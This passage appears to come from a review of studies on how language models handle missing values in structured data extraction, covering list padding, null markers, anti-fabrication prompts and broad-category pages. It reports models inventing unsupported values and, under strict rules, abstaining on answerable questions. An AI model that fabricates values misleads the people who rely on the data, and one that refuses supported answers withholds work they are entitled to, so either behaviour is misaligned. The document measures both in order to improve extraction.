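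In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three models for figures that only specialised software can calculate, such as the number of unintended sites that a gene-insertion tool would affect. With a plain prompt, the models invented 97.1–100% of 240 required figures. When coached not to fabricate, two models invented none, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters invented five. Two of the models declined every time, so they must have had some way to do so, which may be why the coaching worked so much better than the instruction in Usman's test.

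### Minimum list lengths in real documents

Usman worked alone and used invented documents that contained nothing relevant. Most documents in an extraction project contain some of the requested information, which gives a model real text to fill the gaps with. Barali and Paudel (2026) tested this case in *Padding to k* on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job adverts and clinical case reports. They registered their analysis plan before the full run.

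Barali and Paudel asked eight open models to list every item of some kind, such as the requests in an email, and set a minimum number of entries in the schema. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, then an unrelated sentence from the email, then the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Barali and Paudel call this padding. The last two entries are unsupported values even though their text comes from the email, because the email doesn't justify calling them requests.

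The table shows how often models listed too many items when the document held fewer than the minimum of three or five. It also shows how often they listed anything for documents with no items, where the minimum was one.

| Condition | Too many items listed | Any item listed for an empty document |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 82.4% |
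| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

The escape value helped a good deal here, unlike in Usman's test with constrained decoding. One likely reason is that, apart from the two smallest, most of Barali and Paudel's models were larger than those Usman ran with constrained decoding. The two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, barely used "N/A" and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. Usman had found that the same two models fabricated in every trial with escape values. Barali and Paudel's prompt also explicitly told the models to use "N/A" if the information was not available.

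Even so, allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum list length left more padded lists than having no minimum (51.0% against 34.5%). The simpler fix is to leave the minimum out. Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% of 9,542 real-world schemas required at least one item in some list, so the empty-document case is relevant outside experiments too.

Automatic retries can undo a correct answer. Many extraction libraries check the output against the schema and return the error message to the model if the check fails. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum, Qwen3.5-9B listed too many items 69.0% of the time, up from 10.0% without retries, and Kimi K3 did so 78.3% of the time, up from 14.0%. Letting the model reason first didn't help. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mentioned the shortfall for nearly nine in ten of the lists it padded.

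### "NA" for species that do not exist

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models about 200 bacteria that don't exist. Some names were pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), some were invented Latin (*Solispira lumina*), and others joined a real genus or species name to an invented one (*Mycobacterium ferrum*). The models had to rate how much they knew about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer with the null marker "NA" if the name was not real or they had no information.

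Across 11,399 answers, the models gave "NA" 66% of the time and claimed some level of knowledge 33.6% of the time. Error rates varied too widely for the average to indicate much about any particular model, from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, which had also fabricated in every one of Usman's trials.

The wording of the question affected the error rate of at least one weak model, Llama 3 8B. Münch and colleagues compared three versions, and the second and third explicitly told the model to answer "NA" for names it did not recognise. Llama 3 8B was wrong about 98% of the invented names with the first version, 97.5% with the second and 74% with the third, which also defined each level of knowledge in detail. The instruction to answer "NA" seems to have had little effect by itself, although the versions differed in other ways too.

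These errors differ from extraction errors. The models had no source text, so the test measures whether they recognise gaps in their stored knowledge, not whether they notice that a document lacks the requested information. They were also rating their own knowledge rather than assigning a trait such as cell shape. Answering "limited" for an unknown bacterium is a mistake under the study's rules, but a milder one than inventing a cell shape for it.

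### Null when a tax case lacks a fact

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) started with 91 short cases on US income tax, each with a known answer, and made 78 versions in which a necessary figure was missing. In one case, they replaced the statement that Alice was paid $39,212 with a statement that she had income. They had models fill in a single number field that could be null, and told them in the prompt to return null if the facts did not determine the tax.

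They also made 108 self-contradictory versions, such as one in which a couple filed both jointly and separately. The table gives the share of cases in which each model abstained, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Fact missing | Facts contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% |
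| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% |

All six models used null for missing facts at least some of the time, so a nullable field and a plain instruction partly work. As with the two error rates for extraction, a high rate of null use has to be read alongside how often the model abstains when there is an answer. Sonnet also abstained on 16.5% of the original cases, which had answers, whereas GPT-5 mini answered all of them.

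When the models gave a number for a case with a missing fact, it was almost never the original answer (at most 1.3% of cases). The original cases have been public since 2020, so a model could have memorized them, but the low figure suggests that these errors were guesses or calculations that used a substitute for the missing fact. Qwen3.7-Plus answered $0 in 47% of these cases, which is what a calculation would give if it treated the missing income as zero. Sadowski and Chudziak rightly count this as an error rather than an abstention, because some taxpayers do owe nothing.

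The contradictory cases show a limit of null markers. The four models that were accurate on the original cases rarely returned null for the contradictory ones, and gave the original answer 63–76% of the time. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models to check the facts without calculating anything, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. A check for missing facts would have been less useful, because across all six models it also reported missing facts in 80% of the original cases.

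### Prompts that order a placeholder

Some developers deal with blank required fields by telling the model what to put there. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, test whether models can extract data from images such as screenshots, charts and scanned documents. Their prompt has a rule for each type of required field that the model can't fill:

| Field type | Placeholder |
|---|---|
| Closed list | the first permitted value |
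| Text | # |
| Number | 0 |
| Yes or no | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |
| List with a minimum length | that many placeholder entries |

A default in the schema overrides these, and the model may use null only where the schema allows it. The same prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values.

The rules suit a benchmark because they give every blank required field one correct answer, and Feng and colleagues also used them to write the reference answers. In a real dataset they would do harm. A "#" is easy to find and remove later, but software could not tell a 0, a false or the first value on a list from a value that the model had found in the text. If the specimen note's country field were an alphabetical closed list, the rules would enter Afghanistan for every specimen without a stated country. The warranty claim that consists only of a part number would get the tone "mixed", the first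 value on its list, which is also what the decoder would probably have forced.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a similar rule in a prompt for medical calculations. If a patient's note doesn't settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has a history of diabetes, the model must assume the answer is false and must not flag the value as missing. A doctor calculating a risk score might well assume the same. But if the inputs are later reused as data, they will show that the patient has no history of diabetes even if the note never mentioned it.

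People who write test questions can also confuse zero with missing. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects an earlier benchmark of questions about long documents, which had 287 questions beginning "how many". The answer key gave 0 for 14 of them because the document had none of the items asked about. It gave "Not answerable" for 56 others, some of almost identical form, so no consistent policy could score well on both groups.

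### Which null marker to use

No published experiment seems to have given models the same documents and compared null, an omitted key, a phrase such as "not stated" and an empty string. The choice between them has to rest on what each marker can express and on a few studies of related questions.

| Marker | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| null | any field whose schema permits it | gives no reason for the gap |
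| Omitted key | optional fields | looks the same as a skipped field |
| "not stated" | text fields and closed lists | breaks number and date fields, and models may vary the wording |
| Empty string | text fields | easy to mistake for a processing error |

The ambiguity of omitted keys caused trouble in *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray, which coats surfaces with metal powder. The project could settle some cases from a companion field. If the model had recorded that an optional step did not take place, the step's missing details were presumably blank. The July 2026 paper on *ExtractBench* scores an omitted key and a null the same way, unlike the three-state scheme of Ferguson and colleagues. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it would hide skipped fields from anyone running a pipeline.

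An empty string at least shows that the model reached the field. One baseline prompt in *AgenticIE* (2025), a study of extraction from regulatory documents, requires an empty string when a relevant key has no value. The next line allows the model to use "semantic reasoning" to infer values that the text doesn't state explicitly. An empty string therefore means that the model neither found nor inferred a value, whereas under an explicit-only rule it would mean only that the model found no stated value.

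The wording of an escape value may matter less than whether there is one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had much the same effect, as did the irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which the models treated as placeholders for uncertainty.

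The same experiment suggests that escape values can cause omissions. When Ling and colleagues removed that option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, so the option had prevented more correct answers than wrong ones. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options made little difference. Yes-or-no fields may be more prone to these omissions than fields with a longer list of options, but nobody appears to have tested that on extraction.

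Yes-or-no fields also need a clear line between "no" and "not stated". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had a model answer 17 such questions about hospital discharge summaries, with "yes", "no" and "not_documented" as the permitted values. "No" was for cases in which the summary explicitly ruled something out. Murin ran three differently worded prompts on 6,500 summaries and compared the answers:

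| Type of disagreement | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|
| "no" against "not_documented" | 68.6% |
| "yes" against "not_documented" | 29.4% |
| "yes" against "no" | 1.9% |

Merging "no" with "not_documented" necessarily removes the largest group of disagreements, and it cut the total from 24,523 to 7,688. It also discards the difference between a patient whose doctors ruled out kidney injury and one whose summary never mentions the kidneys. Murin had no human answers to compare with, so the figures show that the boundary between the two values is unstable, but not which prompt led to the correct boundary. Switching to a larger model with the same prompt changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. A team that changes models halfway through a project could therefore change the meaning of its null marker without noticing.

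*Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which describes a pipeline for case reports on sarcoma (a type of cancer), uses different markers for different kinds of gap. The model returns "unknown" when the abstract doesn't give a number and an empty list when it doesn't mention a category. If an answer fails the checks three times, the software leaves the field out of the record and logs the error, so an omitted key always means a failed extraction. The pipeline sends error messages back to the model, as in Barali and Paudel's retries, but "unknown" and the empty list both pass its checks, so the model is never asked to retry when it abstains.

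## Experiments that change the instruction: rules against inference and guessing

Adding an explicit-only rule to a prompt costs almost nothing and leaves the schema as it is. The rule is usually several instructions in one. Here is what each of them should prevent, with examples from the specimen note that begins "E. alba":

| Instruction | What it should prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use only this text | values from stored knowledge | "Australia" as the country |
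| Do not infer | conclusions the text doesn't state | "wetland" as the habitat, because of the lagoon |
| Do not expand abbreviations | a short form turned into one of several long ones | "Eucalyptus alba" |
| Return null if the value is absent | invented entries | "1042" as the collector's number |
| Quote the evidence | values that no passage supports | "Myrtaceae" as the family |

The instructions overlap, since "Eucalyptus alba" breaks at least the first three. They also suit some projects better than others. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), for example, describes maternity forms on which staff write "NAD" for "no abnormalities detected", and its prompt included an instruction to resolve such abbreviations.

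Unlike the prohibitions, the null instruction gives the model something to write. The prompt in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) requires the model to include every requested key, with a null value if the scanned text lacks the field.

*BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for collecting data on battery ageing, gives an unusually exact version of the quotation rule. Any value other than null needs a verbatim passage from the source that entails the value. Software can easily check that the passage is in the source, but deciding whether it entails the value takes judgement. For example, a model could support "Myrtaceae" with a genuine quotation of "E. alba", even though the quotation doesn't state the family.

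### The "Don't Make It Up" study

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured both what such a rule prevents and what it makes worse. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about two million tokens, which they condensed to fit each model's limit. No model could have learned the invented facts in training.

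Each quiz had 30 questions testing three abilities. Literal extraction meant finding facts stated word for word in the text, logical inference meant drawing conclusions that followed from the facts, and faithfulness meant not inventing an answer when the text had none.

The standard prompt told models to give the most logical answer that followed directly and clearly from the text when the story didn't state one. The "Don't Make It Up" prompt kept this instruction but banned assumptions and inference beyond the text, and it added a set phrase for missing answers, "Not mentioned in the text or story". The study therefore tested a null marker and a prohibition together. It did not test a strict explicit-only rule, because both prompts allowed clear inference.

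In the main experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put the facts in a single paragraph. They varied the paragraph's position and the length of the text, from 10% to 100% of each model's limit, which gave 100 quizzes per model for each prompt. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the standard prompt first and "Don't Make It Up" second.

| Model | Literal extraction | Logical inference | Faithfulness |
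|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

Only ChatGPT-5-mini changed much. The rule removed about 60% of its fabrications, but the model also missed more facts that were in the text. DeepSeek gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than a point of literal extraction. Gemini and Claude hardly changed, even though they had room to improve. With the rule, they still fell 13 and 18 points short of full faithfulness.

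A model that refused every question would score 100% for faithfulness, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili think refusals explain some of ChatGPT-5-mini's gain. Its faithfulness rose most in the long texts where it found fewer facts than before. At its full 272,000-token limit, faithfulness rose from 73% to 90% while literal extraction fell from 89% to 72%.

The paper also argues that strict prompts harm inference more than literal extraction. That holds for ChatGPT-5-mini at full length, where inference fell by 20 points and literal extraction by 17. On average, though, literal extraction fell more, by 6.1 points compared with 3.7 for inference.

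GPT-5-mini graded all the answers, although it was apparently also one of the models tested. A human grader agreed with it on 59 of 60 sampled answers, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of several per cent.

A second experiment may be closer to extraction from long reports, where the values are rarely all in one paragraph. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a full-length text in nine patterns. Averaged over the patterns, ChatGPT-5-mini's literal extraction fell from 72% to 49% under the rule. DeepSeek's fell from 98% to 89%, although the rule had barely lowered it in the first experiment. Each average seems to be based on only 90 answers.

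### When the rule lowers the total number of errors

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many fields are blank. With *b* again as the share of blank fields, let *c* be the share of stated values that the rule causes the model to lose, and *g* the amount by which it lowers the fabrication rate. The rule adds (1 − *b*) × *c* errors per field and removes *b* × *g*, so it lowers the total only if

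*b* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

With the rule, ChatGPT-5-mini's literal extraction fell by 6.1 points. If 100% minus faithfulness stands in for the fabrication rate, that rate fell by 15.7 points, from 25.9% to 10.2%. The rule would then leave the total number of errors unchanged when 6.1 / (6.1 + 15.7), or about 28%, of fields are blank. In a table of 1,000 fields, it would raise errors from about 58 to 98 if 10% were blank, and lower them from about 148 to 100 if 50% were blank.

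The same sum gives very different answers for other parts of the study:

| Model and text | Stated values lost (points) | Fabrications avoided (points) | Break-even share of blank fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini, all lengths | 6.1 | 15.7 | 28% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, full length | 17.0 | 17.0 | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, full length, scattered facts | 23.3 | 21.1 | 53% |
| DeepSeek, all lengths | 0.7 | 4.5 | 13% |
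| DeepSeek, full length, scattered facts | 8.9 | 3.3 | 73% |

These figures illustrate the method and shouldn't serve as thresholds for a real project. They come from quiz questions about a novel, and the last one reflects a net change of only 11 answers. The shortest text given to ChatGPT-5-mini was about 27,000 tokens long, so the rule might do less harm on a short document such as a specimen label.

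The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a fabricated value does *w* times as much harm as a lost one, the break-even point becomes *c* / (*c* + *w* × *g*). With *w* = 3, it falls from 28% to about 11%. *BatteryLake* avoids choosing a weight by limiting the share of filled values that may be wrong, then aiming to fill as many fields as possible within that limit.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) gives a real value of *b*. It covers 1,342 Portuguese reports on coronary artery examinations, each with ten fields for blood-flow measurements, and 86.4% of the fields were blank. The study also treats a false measurement as worse than a missed one. Both facts seem to favour a strict rule.

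But the 15.7-point gain from the Balzac study would be impossible here. Without examples, Llama 3 8B detected measurements with 87.2% precision and 88.5% recall, which implies that it filled only about 2% of the blank fields, so a rule could remove at most those 2 points. Blank fields outnumber stated ones by more than six to one, however, so a rule that kept all of them empty would still reduce total errors unless it lost more than about 13% of the stated values. A team needs to measure *c* and *g* on its own hand-checked sample, with and without the rule, rather than take them from another study.

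### Adding one instruction at a time

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, came closest to testing the parts of a rule separately. Three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions from five supplied passages. The first prompt included an instruction to use only the passages. The second added an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and the third also included one to reason about whether they did before deciding.

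All three prompts required a JSON record with a "decision" field set to either "answer" or "abstain", and a decoder enforced this format. The models could therefore abstain even under the first prompt. The table shows how often they answered.

| Prompt | Answer missing from passages | False answer planted | Answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if information is missing | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
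| Also reason about this first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |

When the passages lacked the answer, the first prompt was nearly enough to stop the models from answering, except that Phi-4-mini still answered 26.7% of the time on one of the two question sets. The instruction to abstain cut this to 1.0%, but when the passages did contain the answer, it also lowered the model's answer rate on that set from 89.0% to 56.2%.

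These results look inconsistent with Usman's. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Usman's test, the models fabricated in every trial under constrained decoding, even with escape values. In Setiawan's, they answered at most 3.6% of the questions whose answers were missing. One possible reason is that Setiawan's models had to choose between "answer" and "abstain" before writing anything else, whereas Usman's had to abstain separately in each field. The tasks also differed, and models may be more likely to guess a crowd's mood than a singer's name. Adding a "decision" field to Usman's schema would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

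When the answer was present, the instruction to abstain turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. That is a loss of about 5.8 correct answers per 100 questions, roughly equal to the average reduction in fabrications when the answer was missing. The two effects would therefore balance if the answer were missing for about 50% of questions.

The figures for planted answers matter less for extraction. For example, Setiawan edited a passage to name Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and counted any answer as a failure. An extraction model that returned "Anne Archer" would be reporting what the text states, so the value would be false but supported. An explicit-only rule isn't meant to catch such values. Setiawan similarly says that these prompts address whether the text is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

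*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on stored knowledge. One type of question asked for a state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on 1 January 2015, but the text gave only the figure for another year. The test used questions that each of six open models could already answer correctly without any text. The researchers instructed the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable text was missing or contradictory.

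| Response when the text covered the wrong date, place or subject | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, from stored knowledge | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Value taken from the text | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The correct answers in the first row are true but unsupported, like "Myrtaceae" on the specimen record. The instruction removed most of them, but it only halved the number of values that were in the text but belonged to another year, place or subject. An extraction model could make the same mistake with a contract that gives last year's fee but not this year's.

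When the text gave the right value, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%. If every unsupported answer counts as an error, the break-even point would be only about 10%, because these models used so much stored knowledge without the instruction. Wang and colleagues note that the instruction changed several things at once, so the results don't show which change caused the effects.

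*CLADE* (2026) also found a loss of correct answers. An instruction to abstain if a page named only a broad category lowered the score by 6.3 points on pages that named the exact answer. But *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that a system prompt describing situations in which models shouldn't answer increased abstention without significantly reducing answers to other questions. Describing those situations might lose fewer correct answers than a general ban on guessing. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same documents.

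### Inference, abbreviations and quotations

There is even less evidence for the other three parts of the rule. No published experiment seems to have tested any of them on its own in an extraction task.

The closest test of "do not infer" is Usman's instruction about sentiment, which also required models to state that there was no reaction data. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili allowed clear inference under both prompts, so their results don't show what a complete ban on inference would do. A useful experiment would sort the correct values into copied values, light inferences and heavy inferences, then count how many of each the ban removed. If the ban removed both M. Ortiz as the collector and Myrtaceae as the family, a single accuracy figure might not show that both were lost.

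The closest comparison for abbreviations comes from *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, but it can't isolate the effect of the abbreviation instruction. Resolving abbreviations was one of 16 areas covered by the optimised prompt's rules, and the template changed too, from blank fields to fields with lists of permitted values. The lists introduced errors, as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often copied the whole list into the field instead of choosing from it. The instruction also told models to expand abbreviations, which an explicit-only rule would forbid, so even an isolated effect would not show whether a ban on expansion works.

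The sarcoma pipeline in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* accepts a non-empty answer only if it comes with a quotation that occurs in the abstract, ignoring case and spacing. Nobody seems to have measured whether asking for a quotation changes the model's value. A model that finds nothing to quote might return null, or it might keep its guess and attach the nearest relevant sentence. Testing this would require running the model on the same documents with and without the request, and comparing the answers before any software rejected them.

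### Asking first whether the value is there

Another approach splits the task into two steps. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), the model first answers "YES", "NO" or "MAYBE" to whether a document contains each of 17 fields, such as a dam's location or its power capacity. It then extracts only the fields marked "YES" or "MAYBE". Including the "MAYBE" fields protects against omissions, but the second prompt then needs its own null marker, or the uncertainty marked by "MAYBE" will be lost.

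Setiawan's third prompt tested a similar idea within a single answer by having the models reason first, and the benefit was small. Reasoning first barely changed the results when the answer was missing, because the models already abstained almost every time. With some irrelevant passages mixed in, it also raised abstention on questions they could answer from 8.7% to 11.5%. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases suggest that a separate check could be worse, since models that checked for missing facts reported some in 80% of the cases where none were missing.

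A check at the end of the prompt looks more promising, though there is little evidence. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) compared prompts for extracting the onset of a patient's symptoms. Both versions included reasoning steps and worked examples, but only one had the model verify its own answer. Verification raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.86 to 0.94. The paper attributes the improvement to fewer hallucinations, but the F1 score alone can't establish that, because finding more of the stated values would also raise it. The comparison also covered only one field.

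### Worked examples and rewritten rules

Prompts often include worked examples as well as rules. The coronary study compared a prompt without examples, one with three example reports, and one whose examples contained impossible measurements. Impossible measurements make copying from the examples easy to detect, because software can discard any value outside the possible range. For Llama 3 8B, precision was 87.2%, 86.5% and 87.0% respectively, and recall was 88.5%, 87.7% and 87.2%. The other two general-purpose models showed equally small differences.

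So few blank fields were filled without examples that adding examples could do little to reduce the number. The study also did not test negative examples, such as a wrong record with "Australia" crossed out and null written in its place. Their effect on unsupported values remains unknown.

In *Hallucinations in Structured Extraction*, Kazlaris, Diamantaras and colleagues (2026) looked for the prompt rules that were failing. The task was semantic role labelling, marking the exact words in a sentence that show who did what, to whom, when and where. The model had to cite one prompt rule for every label it assigned, so they could group the errors by rule. An automatic optimiser then rewrote the parts of the prompt associated with the most errors, which improved precision and recall without retraining.

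The cited rules helped find errors but did not fully explain them. When Kazlaris and colleagues altered the rules, they found that stored knowledge also influenced the labels, so a model may cite a rule that had little to do with its answer. The method could still work for extraction. A museum could list the permitted steps for each field, such as copying a name or reformatting a date, and have the model cite one for every value. If the model had cited the locality rule for most of the errors in a hand-checked sample, the museum could rewrite only that rule.

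## Experiments with texts that name only a genus, family or disease group

Suppose M. Ortiz's note had begun "Eucalyptus, in flower" instead of "E. alba". The species could not be the daisy or the heron, but it could be any of several hundred eucalypts. The correct species entry would be null. A model might still enter a well-known eucalypt, because knowing the genus makes the question look answerable.

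In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma treat a text that names only a broader group as a separate case, between one that states the exact value and one that gives no value. To see how often this occurs, they first took 3,444 known facts about drugs and diseases and searched the drug's Wikipedia article and research abstracts. The text named the exact disease for 22.5% of the facts, only a broader disease group for 13.3%, and neither for the rest. For 23,694 interactions between species, such as a butterfly feeding on a plant, Wikipedia named the exact partner in 3.9% of cases and only its genus or family in 7.1%.

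### Sufficient and insufficient text

Earlier work did not separate this case from a complete absence of information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Every other text is insufficient, whether incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Inferring that Ali lives in France still requires knowledge of geography, so a strict explicit-only rule would still forbid it.

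Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 115 difficult questions, 45.2% of which came with insufficient text. When the text was insufficient, the models abstained 50–73% of the time, answered wrongly 15–40% of the time and answered correctly 8–23% of the time. Some correct answers came from stored knowledge, and others from lucky guesses between a few options. In extraction, such correct answers would be true but unsupported values.

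With only two labels, the results can't show whether naming a broad category makes a model more likely to guess than saying nothing relevant.

### Three kinds of page

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or which disease rules out its use. Each question came with a page of up to 1,800 characters about the drug. The page included the exact disease for 300 questions ("named"), only a broader disease group for 256 ("family-only"), and neither for 300 ("silent").

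The models chose between five diseases and "Not enough information to tell", much as they would in a closed-list field with an escape value. The four wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one where possible, so that the group name would not rule them out. The main analysis covers three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the 481 questions for which this was true of all four. Precision excludes questions on which a model abstained.

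| Model | Abstained, silent page | Abstained, family-only page | Precision, named page | Precision, family-only page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 90.6% | 53.3% |

Precision overstates how well the models would do at extraction, where any specific disease chosen from a page that names only a family is an unsupported value, even if the guess is right. By that standard, Qwen gave unsupported values for about 45% of these questions, Granite for 57% and OLMo for 82%.

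### Measuring the effect of the page

The family-only and silent pages concern different facts, so the difference in abstention could come from the questions rather than the pages. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also asked every question without a page and measured how much the page changed the answer.

For a question *q*, let *a*₁(*q*) be 1 if the model abstains with the page and 0 if it answers, and let *a*₀(*q*) be the same without the page. The effect of the page is

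*d*(*q*) = *a*₁(*q*) − *a*₀(*q*),

which is +1 if the page turns an answer into an abstention, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if nothing changes. If *F* is the set of family-only questions and *S* the set of silent ones, the measure is

Δ = (average of *d* over *F*) − (average of *d* over *S*).

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The first subtraction removes the model's tendency to abstain on a question before it reads anything, and the second compares the two kinds of page. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The second row is from a repeat experiment with 900 questions about species interactions.

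| Questions | Change with a silent page | Change with a family-only page | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and diseases | +28.5 | +14.7 | −13.8 |
| Species interactions | +12.1 | −2.3 | −14.3 |

For diseases, a family-only page made the models more cautious than no page did, but the increase was only about half as large as with a silent page. For species, a family-only page made the models slightly less cautious than no page did.

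The choice of measure matters most for Qwen. It abstained 28.5 points less often with family-only pages than with silent ones, but it also abstained 27.3 points less often on the same questions without a page, so the page explains only about 1 point of the difference. The average effect for diseases comes almost entirely from OLMo (−22.1) and Granite (−18.2).

The extra answers about diseases were split fairly evenly between wrong (7.7 points) and correct (6.1 points, a gain that could be due to chance). The extra answers about species were mostly wrong, and precision on family-only pages was 22–28%, compared with 20% for picking one of the five species at random. One page says that caterpillars of the American painted lady, a butterfly, feed on pussytoes (*Antennaria*) among other plants. All five options were species of *Antennaria*. All three models abstained without the page, but OLMo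 and Granite picked different wrong species when given it.

Models were more prone to name a specific disease when the disease group was small. Δ was about −17 to −18 points for groups with up to 20 members and −6.5 points for larger groups, though the −6.5 could be due to chance.

### Replacing the exact name with a broader one

A second test kept the question the same and edited the page. The researchers took 130 disease questions and 255 species questions whose pages named the answer. In one version they replaced the name with the broader group or genus, and in another they deleted every sentence containing it. The averages for the three models were:

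| Version of the page | Diseases: abstained | Diseases: wrong | Species: abstained | Species: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 11% | 29% | 7% |
| Broader name instead | 31% | 20% | 49% | 18% |
| Sentence deleted | 48% | 15% | 77% | 11% |

The models abstained less often when the broader name remained than when the sentence was deleted, although neither version contains the answer. The difference was 17.4 percentage points for diseases and 27.7 for species. Qwen abstained on 44% of the disease pages with a broader name and 70% of those with the sentence deleted.

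This is better evidence of cause than the first comparison, though deletion removes the whole sentence as well as the name. The sentence "this drug is used to treat pneumonia" implies that the question has an answer, and deleting it removes that cue too. Replacing it with "this drug is used to treat a disease" would show how much of the effect comes from the category itself.

### Moxifloxacin and pneumonia

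The database behind the questions lists the antibiotic moxifloxacin as a treatment for *Klebsiella* pneumonia, which is caused by a particular bacterium. The page says only that the drug treats pneumonia. The options included *Klebsiella* pneumonia, Legionnaires' disease, "pneumonia caused by gram negative bacteria" and abstaining.

All five models tested, including two Qwen models of different sizes, chose a disease, and all five answers were wrong according to the answer key. Two models chose Legionnaires' disease and three chose the gram-negative option. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave its choice a probability of 1.00.

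Some answers scored as wrong against the study's answer key are true. Moxifloxacin does treat Legionnaires' disease, although the database doesn't list that use, and *Klebsiella* is a gram-negative bacterium. These answers are still unsupported, because the text gives no reason to choose one kind of pneumonia over another. The extraction record should leave the specific disease null and give "pneumonia" if the schema allows a broad term.

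### Confidence, model size and a warning in the prompt

Rayeed and colleagues tried three simple fixes. The first was to accept an answer only if the model gave it a high probability. They tested this by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.73–0.87 on disease pages that named the disease, 0.59–0.72 on family-only disease pages and 0.52–0.68 on family-only species pages. The 14-billion-parameter model gave its wrong guesses an average probability of 0.99 and its right ones 0.98. Even a threshold that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would accept every correct guess, although the page didn't support it.

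That larger model didn't help much either. It abstained on 58.6% of family-only pages, compared with 55.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and its precision was a point lower.

The third fix was a sentence telling the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category of diseases. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on family-only pages, but it also rose by 14.0 points on silent pages and by 9.1 points on named pages, where the answer was available. That last increase caused the 6.3-point loss of correct answers mentioned in the previous section. The models seem to have become more cautious in general instead of learning to recognise a broad category. OLMo's abstention on family-only pages rose from 18.1% to 56.3%, while Granite's fell slightly.

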